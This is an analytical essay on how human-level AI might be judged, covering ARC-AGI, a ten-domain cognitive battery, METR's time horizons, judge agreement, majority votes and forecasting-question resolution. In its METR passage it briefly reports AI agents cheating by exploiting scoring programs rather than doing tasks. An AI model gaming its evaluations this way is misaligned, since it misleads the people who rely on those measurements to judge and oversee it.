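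ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, may not help test Chollet's criterion. Faisal reports that it will target tasks that require new ideas. If regular people also find those tasks hard, a machine could fail them and still meet the criterion. The change of direction might suggest that tasks easy for people and hard for AI are running out, though ARC Prize could have other reasons for it.

### Ten domains and one average

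ARC relies on one kind of task, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a battery of cognitive tests. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of its mental abilities. The battery follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

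| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 comes from the tests of seeing and hearing. Both models scored zero on storing new memories, which includes recalling the name of someone met the day before or applying a format learned earlier in the week.

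The total can hide such a gap. Suppose system A gets full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage, while system B gets 9 out of 10 in every domain. Both total 90%, but A couldn't do a job that required it to remember last week, and B probably could. This matters less with people, because their abilities tend to go together, and someone who excels in nine domains is unlikely to score zero in the tenth.

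A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, would give A zero and B 90%. But it is too sensitive to scores near zero. Raising A's memory score from zero to 1% of the maximum would raise its result from zero to 63%. A simpler remedy is to require a minimum score in every domain as well as a high average, as Barnett's AGI question on Metaculus once did for the subjects in MMLU.

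*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the weights, the adaptation of human tests and the way of combining scores are all discretionary. GPT-5 would score 67% if mathematics counted double and memory storage not at all, but 47% if those two weights were swapped. Equal weights, though the obvious neutral choice, make speed as important as reasoning.

A small Manifold market, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, already uses the battery as its resolution criterion. In an early snapshot, traders gave a 44% chance of a qualifying system before 2030 and 70% before 2035. The 95% threshold excludes any system that scores zero in a domain, because it could score at most 90% overall. But a system could still pass with slightly over half marks in memory storage if it had full marks elsewhere.

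The market depends on a system being "eventually judged" to be above the threshold, and judging would take some work. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their definition describes kinds of task, with examples, and is not a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Anyone can assess a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They argue that this makes the definition more robust than a fixed set of questions, but it is also less reproducible, because two assessors could choose different tests or disagree about whether a model's voice sounds natural.

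Models have advanced greatly since GPT-5, so its 57% is an outdated guide to current AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from the original table.

### Leaks, saturation and version numbers

Fixed questions have a weakness that manual assessment can avoid. Once they are public, they can end up in the text that developers use for training. If a fraction *c* of the items has leaked, and a model gets all of those right and a fraction *a* of the others, its score is

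$$c + (1 - c)\,a$$

A model that can really solve 75% of a test's items will score 85% if 40% of the items have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. ARC puzzle files store colours as numbers. By late 2025 some models matched these numbers to the correct colours without having been told the mapping, so they had probably seen ARC data in training.

Comparing scores on public and sealed items can reveal leakage, but only if the two sets are equally hard and large enough. In its smaller run, o3 scored seven points higher on the public set than on the semi-private one. Leakage of 29% of the public puzzles would produce that gap, but chance could also produce it because the semi-private set has only 100 puzzles.

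A test can also stop being useful without any leak, because most good models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years. A question that runs to 2040 may therefore rely on a test that researchers abandoned long before. One response is to examine the old test more closely. *PotARCin* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated and asks whether a system that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks.

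To limit leakage, Sarma and colleagues recommend sealed items under strict access controls, monthly updates, or new questions generated for each test. Sealing works best when entrants submit their systems to be run offline, as in the Kaggle contest. A company that won't hand over its model has to receive the puzzles on its own servers, which is a reason to keep semi-private and private sets separate. Outsiders also can't check sealed items for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever keeps them.

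But the updated items may be harder, so a model that scored 86% in May might score 83% in June without having changed. Testers can correct for this by running a few older models on both sets of items and measuring the difference in their scores.

Version numbers at least show which test a forecast refers to. In a Metaculus question on a list saved by Longterm Wiki, 724 forecasters predicted the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027. Their estimate in March 2026 was 91.4%, very close to the 91.25% that won the Kaggle contest in December, although a higher score on another test set could still change the answer.

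However, specifying a test's version number doesn't ensure that the test will stay in use. ARC Prize is retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its Kaggle contests, so a forecast about a private-set score in 2030 could be resolved only if someone still had the sealed puzzles and was willing to test systems on them.

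## METR's time horizon as a forecasting target

METR reports AI performance in terms of the time a person would need for a task, a unit that could remain useful when the set of tasks changes. By contrast, a score of 85% on one version of ARC can't be compared with 85% on the next. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

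### From task times to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 version of METR's test, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the answers. METR first has skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of each task's successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

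The AI then gets the same instructions and usually six runs at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p(t)* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, α reflects the AI's general ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ *t*₅₀ = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4, so log₂ *t*₈₀ = (α − ln 4)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives

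$$t_{80} = t_{50} \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.7, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, for example from two to one at 30 minutes to even at 59. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

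The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 AIs with a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate could change the horizon a lot.

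### What the LEAP panel expected

In the spring 2026 survey that also asked about a vote on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year and the date when an AI would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The last two rows of the table show how fast the horizon would have to double to match each group's medians, if each forecast year is taken to mean the end of that year.

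| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 80% success at eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | 39 months | 20 months | 93 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes below the experts' forecast.

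The medians for 2026 follow the historical trend, but the later dates require an abrupt slowdown. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027. Some panelists may have expected progress to stall. Others may not have compared their two answers, or may have read "8 hours or more" as including projects that last for weeks.

A question that asked for METR's highest published figure would have had the same answer in October as in May, although better models were available. An August copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still gave the May value as the latest and listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a value. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

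METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

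If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and β is still about 0.7, the 80% horizon is about 10 hours. All three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 would then be too low by a factor of about three, and the eight-hour milestone would have arrived two years before even the superforecasters' date. The first conclusion is safer, because β would have to fall below 0.4 to bring the 80% horizon under 3.4 hours, while a β just below 0.6 would bring it under eight.

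METR's time horizon is hard to forecast, even for people who work at METR. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long. A work week is at the upper end of the January range and well below the March guess.

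### Getting the same number twice

METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Repeating the measurement is harder because some of the tasks are private, and METR runs them only with providers that don't keep the data.

Even METR would get a somewhat different number from another sample of tasks. In January, METR (2026) stressed how imprecise the horizons are, citing Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding tasks narrowed that interval, but the interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, was wide again, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

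The intervals are so wide because there are few tasks hard enough to show where the best models fail. By Cotra's count, 19 software engineering tasks in the set take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With a β of 0.7, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of 32 hours, so Time Horizon 1.1 could hardly measure a model that reached the threshold in LEAP's eight-hour question.

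The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR's contractors have about five years' experience on average, and each task typically gets about four attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks, those attempts were unavailable or unusable, and METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Whether an AI can do eight-hour tasks therefore depends mostly on estimates of how long those tasks take people.

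*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Stronger contractors may have done the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

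The software that connects a model to its tools matters less for METR's time horizon than it did for ARC-AGI-3. When METR switched to another evaluation system, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the enlarged task set, o3 scored almost the same with both systems. But METR picks the agent software for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, and an outsider might pick differently.

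METR's scoring still relies on human judgement because an AI may cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then decide which scores to change. Their decisions could settle LEAP's question. Suppose an AI passes 80% of eight-hour tasks and the reviewers reject one pass in ten as cheating. Its success rate falls to 72%, and with the slope used above, its 80% horizon falls from eight hours to about five.

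METR has also revised its published results. For Time Horizon 1.1 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The table shows how some of the 50% horizons changed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
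| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

A question about whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved "no" in December 2025 and "yes" a month later. The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

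These were reasonable improvements, but they make forecasting questions harder to write. A question tied to Time Horizon 1.1 has a stable meaning, but that version can't measure the best current models. Accepting METR's latest figure instead lets the question keep up with the models, though its threshold may mean something different by the time it resolves.

It would be better to set the threshold as a ratio, such as 2.6 times the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, instead of eight hours, with METR testing both models on the same tasks. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, the error would cancel, which is also why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much steadier than the horizons. However, the older model would have to remain available, and METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for the new version, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

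### What a long horizon shows about human ability

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI could automate all jobs.

One reason is that its contractors start each task without knowing the project. A task that takes them eight hours might take someone who already knows the project much less time, so the horizon is closer to what a new employee or a freelancer could do. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Results vary even within software. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

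A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the tasks chosen. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to another benchmark, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, four times METR's. Its doubling time of about five months is much closer to METR's. A forecast that "AI will reach a 40-hour horizon" therefore needs to specify the benchmark, even if forecasters agree on the pace of progress.

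METR's most serious caveat is that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Each has complete instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the AI's output as a whole. The same problem affects SWE-bench. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

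If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an AI with an automatic success rate of 80% at eight hours would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time. It would have no 80% horizon, because its acceptance rate couldn't exceed 50% even on the shortest tasks. This adjustment is probably too harsh, since maintainers also reject human work, and a human contributor can usually revise it. The fair comparison is with how often the same maintainers accept human-written changes that pass the tests.

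The problem hasn't disappeared with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. METR's November update also included work that relies on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

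METR doesn't treat success on checkable tasks as proof that AI can do a researcher's job. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger claim, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam extends METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. The corresponding figures from company data are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, well above the roughly 10 hours that a 40-hour horizon at 50% would imply. Comparing the same models, Naam still finds a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google.

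Much of that gap could come from impossible tasks, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. Staff may give an AI some tasks that nobody could complete as described. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on feasible tasks would have an 80% horizon of 10 hours on them. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, its 80% horizon on the whole mixture falls to 2.5 hours. At 19% it falls to half an hour, and above 20% the AI has no 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore a fragile measure of performance on messy work, and a company's figure of 12 minutes needn't mean that its AI struggles with every longer task.

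Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain the slow growth, because it would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor. Staff may have given the models harder work as they improved, but the slow growth is still the stronger part of Naam's case.

The horizon can also understate what AI can do. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser and a compiler, and converted a large game to run on a different system. The results weren't perfect, but these projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. The projects were also unusually well specified, which fits METR's view that AI does better on cleaner tasks.

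Cotra doubts whether the measure will stay meaningful at such lengths. Several people can usually divide a month of software work between them, but they can't usefully divide the work of fixing one bug. METR wants tasks that can't be split easily, and counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any size, provided that other AIs can divide up the work and keep track of it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Even so, a question about a one-year horizon might never resolve, because METR might not find enough tasks that take one person a year and can't be split.

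## Which criteria hold across judges and over time

Every criterion for human-level AI leaves something to judgement. Even METR's time horizon, which is among the most technical measures of AI ability, depends on people deciding which runs count as cheating. The criteria differ in where judgement is used and whether an outsider could check it.

| Criterion | Who decides | What is fixed in advance | Who could rerun it | Where judges disagreed | What changed over the years | How an AI could meet it without being human-level |
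|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute imitation game | Lay interrogators | Time limit and format | Any team with volunteers | Students were harder to fool than online workers | Newer models fooled people more | A good persona |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Three judges chosen by a committee | Interview length and vote count | Kurzweil, the committee or the foundation | No test yet | The computer's instructions became decisive | One lucky trial out of several |
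| Metaculus checklists | Metaculus, from a demonstration, a developer's statement or a vote | Four tasks with thresholds | Anyone, but nobody has to | Whether GPT-4.5 met the Turing item | The Loebner Prize ended; the MMLU item got easier | Training for the four tasks |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Bostrom | His name | Nobody | Other public figures already disagree | His standards may change, and he will age | A premature declaration |
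| LEAP vote on AGI | A majority of panelists | A definition tied to 2025 workers | FRI, with another panel | Whether the "slow" scenario had already happened | Membership and mix of professions | An error most panelists share |
| HLMI in researcher surveys | Nobody | A short definition | Anyone can repeat the survey, but it gives no verdict | Two similar definitions gave dates 69 years apart | Other surveys changed the definition | No verdict is possible |
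| OpenAI–Microsoft clause | OpenAI's board, later with an expert panel | A definition that outsiders never saw | Nobody outside | No declaration to dispute | The companies added the panel, then dropped the clause | Large profits from a limited product |
| 85% on ARC | ARC Prize runs the test; a platform reads the score | Puzzles and scoring, often without a budget | Anyone on public puzzles, ARC Prize on sealed ones | Metaculus resolved yes, Manifold no | Three versions and several budgets | Heavy spending or training on the format |
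| Ten-domain cognitive battery | Whoever assesses the model | Domains and weights | Anyone, perhaps with different tests | How to weight the domains | Models outgrew the 2025 scores | A high total despite poor memory |
| METR's time horizon | METR | Tasks and curve, for one version | Anyone for the calculation, METR for the private tasks | Which runs were cheating | New tasks raised GPT-5's figure by 55% | Success only on tasks a program can check |

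A spending limit in both ARC questions would easily have prevented the opposite verdicts. But the readers who disagreed about LEAP's "slow" scenario all had the same text, and a longer description might have added points of disagreement.

Changes in the tests have been easier to see than changes in the observers' judgement. ARC Prize and METR both publish new versions of their tests, so readers can see that an 85% score or a three-hour time horizon no longer means the same thing. The Bostrom question still has its 2022 wording, but if Bostrom's idea of AGI has changed since then, readers can't tell unless he writes about it.

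### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who say "no" to nearly every AI will agree most of the time, even if they have quite different ideas of human-level ability. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

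Suppose judges A and B each decide whether the AI systems in a set of 100 are human-level. In an "early" set hardly any systems are good enough to get a yes, and in a "late" set about half are.

| | Late set | Early set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
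| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the early set, each judge says yes to 6 systems out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11.

Statisticians call this drop a paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that kappa can be low, or even negative, even when the judges agree on almost everything, which leads some statisticians to distrust it. For a forecast of human-level AI, however, the low figure is the useful one, because a question about when AGI arrives resolves at the first yes. In the early set, at least one judge says yes to 11 systems, and both say yes to only one. If the systems are released in random order, A and B would resolve the question on the same date only one time in 11. In the late set, they would do so 82% of the time.

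A single verdict on a single question isn't enough to calculate kappa. The people writing a criterion could still measure it beforehand by asking candidate judges to rate the same archived conversations or work samples. None of the projects in the table seems to have done so.

### What a majority vote adds

A panel can cancel out some of its members' mistakes, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). Suppose each judge independently reaches the correct verdict with probability *p* = 0.7. The majority of three judges is then right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 78%. Five judges reach 84%, nine reach 90%, and a panel of 101 is almost never wrong.

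Judges who read the same articles and share the same assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the judges' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Under a simple model of correlated voters in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, a majority of three is right with probability

$$M = p\,\bigl[\rho + (1-\rho)p\bigr]\,\frac{3 - \rho - 2(1-\rho)p}{1+\rho}$$

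With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 71%, so the two extra judges add about one percentage point.

The formula fits a real panel well. In a student thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three language models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and asked them how each question had resolved. The models were right 82% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.60. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 91% of the time. The formula predicts 82.9% for the majority vote, which matches what Kota observed.

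In another version of the experiment, the models read each other's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy was only 76%. The discussion turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked the others out of correct answers. The models were already less accurate before the discussion, perhaps because their instructions differed, so the result is weak evidence against letting a panel confer.

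Adding judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth from the average correlation φ between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

The nine judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.39), so their votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72% of the questions, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). It would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. When models got a question wrong, they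 picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

People's votes are probably less correlated than language models' votes. The human annotators in Kohli's data were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. But those annotators were ordinary readers. Experts on a panel about AI follow the same laboratories and often the same commentators, so their votes may be more correlated. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce LEAP's 339 experts to about ten independent votes.

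Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that shared evidence also limits how accurate a jury can be. In their model, jurors vote on what the evidence suggests, and the evidence is sometimes misleading. A larger jury interprets the evidence better but can't correct it. Suppose the published results on a new AI point to the correct verdict 80% of the time, and each judge reads them correctly 75% of the time. One judge is then right 65% of the time, five judges 74%, and 101 judges 80%, which is the limit for a panel of any size. With independent evidence, 101 judges who are each right 65% of the time would reach 99.9%.

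Once a panel has a handful of judges, money is better spent on a new test of the AI than on more judges. If all the judges rely on the developer's launch report, a unanimous vote may provide little more evidence than the report itself.

The arithmetic also assumes that a correct verdict exists. If half the panel thinks AGI must include robotics and half doesn't, the vote measures which definition is more popular. Adding judges would measure that popularity more precisely, but wouldn't help determine whether AGI has arrived.

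### Four kinds of change

A criterion that works today can fail later because judges learn what machines can do, people change what they mean by "intelligent", the test or the institution behind it disappears, or the test becomes too easy.

Learning by judges mainly affects imitation games, including the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Barnett's long test. It is unclear how fast judges learn. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot use helped people against GPT-5 in only one of the two tasks. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) discusses an experiment in which people became worse at detecting the machine over eight rounds. Practice without feedback may teach judges very little. Fixed tests such as ARC don't have this problem because their scoring program doesn't change.

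When people change what they mean by intelligence, criteria that depend on a word become less reliable. This affects Bostrom's declaration, OpenAI's charter definition and, most of all, "AGI 2027". In 2002 Kapor could already imagine a machine with a perfect SAT score that he wouldn't call intelligent. LEAP's fixed 2025 standard offers some protection against such shifts, although voters still have to interpret its wording. HLMI's wording also needs interpretation, which is a bigger problem because HLMI has no resolver.

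The biggest problem so far has been that criteria, or the things they depend on, disappear. The Loebner Prize ended, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their clause, and companies have withdrawn models that METR would have needed for comparison. Bostrom's criterion, LEAP and the sealed ARC puzzles all face the same risk, which grows quickly with the length of a forecast. If an institution has a 3% chance of closing each year, it has about an even chance of closing within 23 years, before the LEAP experts' median date for AGI.

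Tests with a maximum score are the most likely to become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, meaning that the scores of the five best models were too close to tell apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, while benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test items private made little difference, but this finding is shaky because only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items.

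Saturation harms some forecasts more than others. A question about when an AI will reach 85% still resolves clearly, but possibly years before human-level AI. A question about the best score in 2035 might resolve at 99%, which would not distinguish a good model from a far better one. METR's horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks in the test. An imitation game is less likely to saturate, because judges can keep asking harder questions.

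### How often questions fail to resolve

Figures on failed questions are scarce. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company FutureSearch, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions on current affairs and resolved them in January 2026. An experienced forecaster then checked 100 of them by hand and judged that three should be annulled. The researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). They put Metaculus's historical rate at about 8% but give no source.

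The comparison doesn't show that AI writes better questions than people do, although the researchers call it a strong validation of their system. The interval includes 8%, and the agents kept only about a tenth of the questions they drafted. Their questions also ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years. All three annulments came from missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one question, and the named source didn't publish the required figure for the other two. A question about 2050 needs a plan for missing data, since this can happen within three months.

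Disputes are rarer than annulments but can involve a lot of money. On the prediction market Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed resolution by putting up a deposit, and holders of the UMA digital token then vote on the answer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found disputes in 558 of about 140,000 events, or 0.4%, but traders had traded $972 million in the disputed markets. More than $200 million of that was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, people disagreed about whether that was a suit, and the token holders voted no. It will be harder still to agree on whether an AI system counts as AGI.

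Wen and colleagues also asked language models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that events cause most disputes and that wording matters little. That conclusion is too strong, since the models may be poor at spotting weak wording. But the result suggests that reading a criterion carefully isn't enough to find its faults, and that writers should test it on awkward cases.

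### Whether an AI resolver is a reproducible test

A language model could apply written criteria to evidence at almost no cost, and anyone with the same model could repeat this. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. The system made four mistakes on the 100 questions the forecaster checked, so its estimated error rate is about 5%.

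Two copies of the agent with identical instructions disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. Assuming each answered yes about 29% of the time, as the whole system did, their kappa was about 0.89. That is high for two judges but low for a supposedly reproducible test, since two people who add up the same ARC results should never disagree.

A repeatable answer is also not necessarily correct. Wen and colleagues ran five models three times each on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. One of OpenAI's models gave the same answer all three times in 86% of the markets but matched the result of the token holders' vote in only 71%. The best model matched it in 90%. The 71% and 90% figures measure only agreement with the vote, and some of the votes were themselves contested.

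The mistakes AI resolvers typically make would matter a great deal for a question about AGI. The Gemini agents never annulled a question and tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. In Kota's study, all three models wrongly answered that a stock index had stayed below a threshold, because their evidence contained only old forecasts and they treated the lack of a report as a no. A model asked whether any AI had passed a two-hour Turing test could make the same mistake. Accuracy was 93% on sports but 58% on questions about companies, which are closer to questions about AI laboratories. Newer models would probably do better.

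An AI resolver could count as a reproducible procedure if its weights, instructions, random settings and evidence all stay fixed. That requires an open-weight model, because companies withdraw their closed models, and an archived set of documents, because web pages change. The reproduced verdict would still be one observer's judgement. A fixed resolver is also easier to game, because a developer could try a hundred versions of an announcement on it and publish the one that produces a yes.

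AI resolvers are more useful for identifying the questions that need a person to resolve them. All three of Kota's models gave the same answer with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and that answer was right 98% of the time. Kota set the confidence cut-off using the same data, so accuracy may be lower on new questions. The question of whether AGI exists would almost certainly fall in the other 53%, which need a person.

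### The case for observers and the case for tests

Observers can reject a system that meets a criterion's wording but not its intent. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, illustrates the gap between wording and intent with a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment. The market therefore resolved no, even though any sensible observer would have said yes.

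The same thing could easily happen with AI. A two-hour Turing test might end ten minutes early, or a laboratory might spend heavily to get a narrow system past a benchmark. A criterion written in 2026 can't anticipate every such case. Gil therefore argues that some ambiguity can be useful if a trusted arbiter resolves the question according to its spirit. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* includes a similar view from a commenter, who finds it very hard to write unambiguous criteria that match the headline question.

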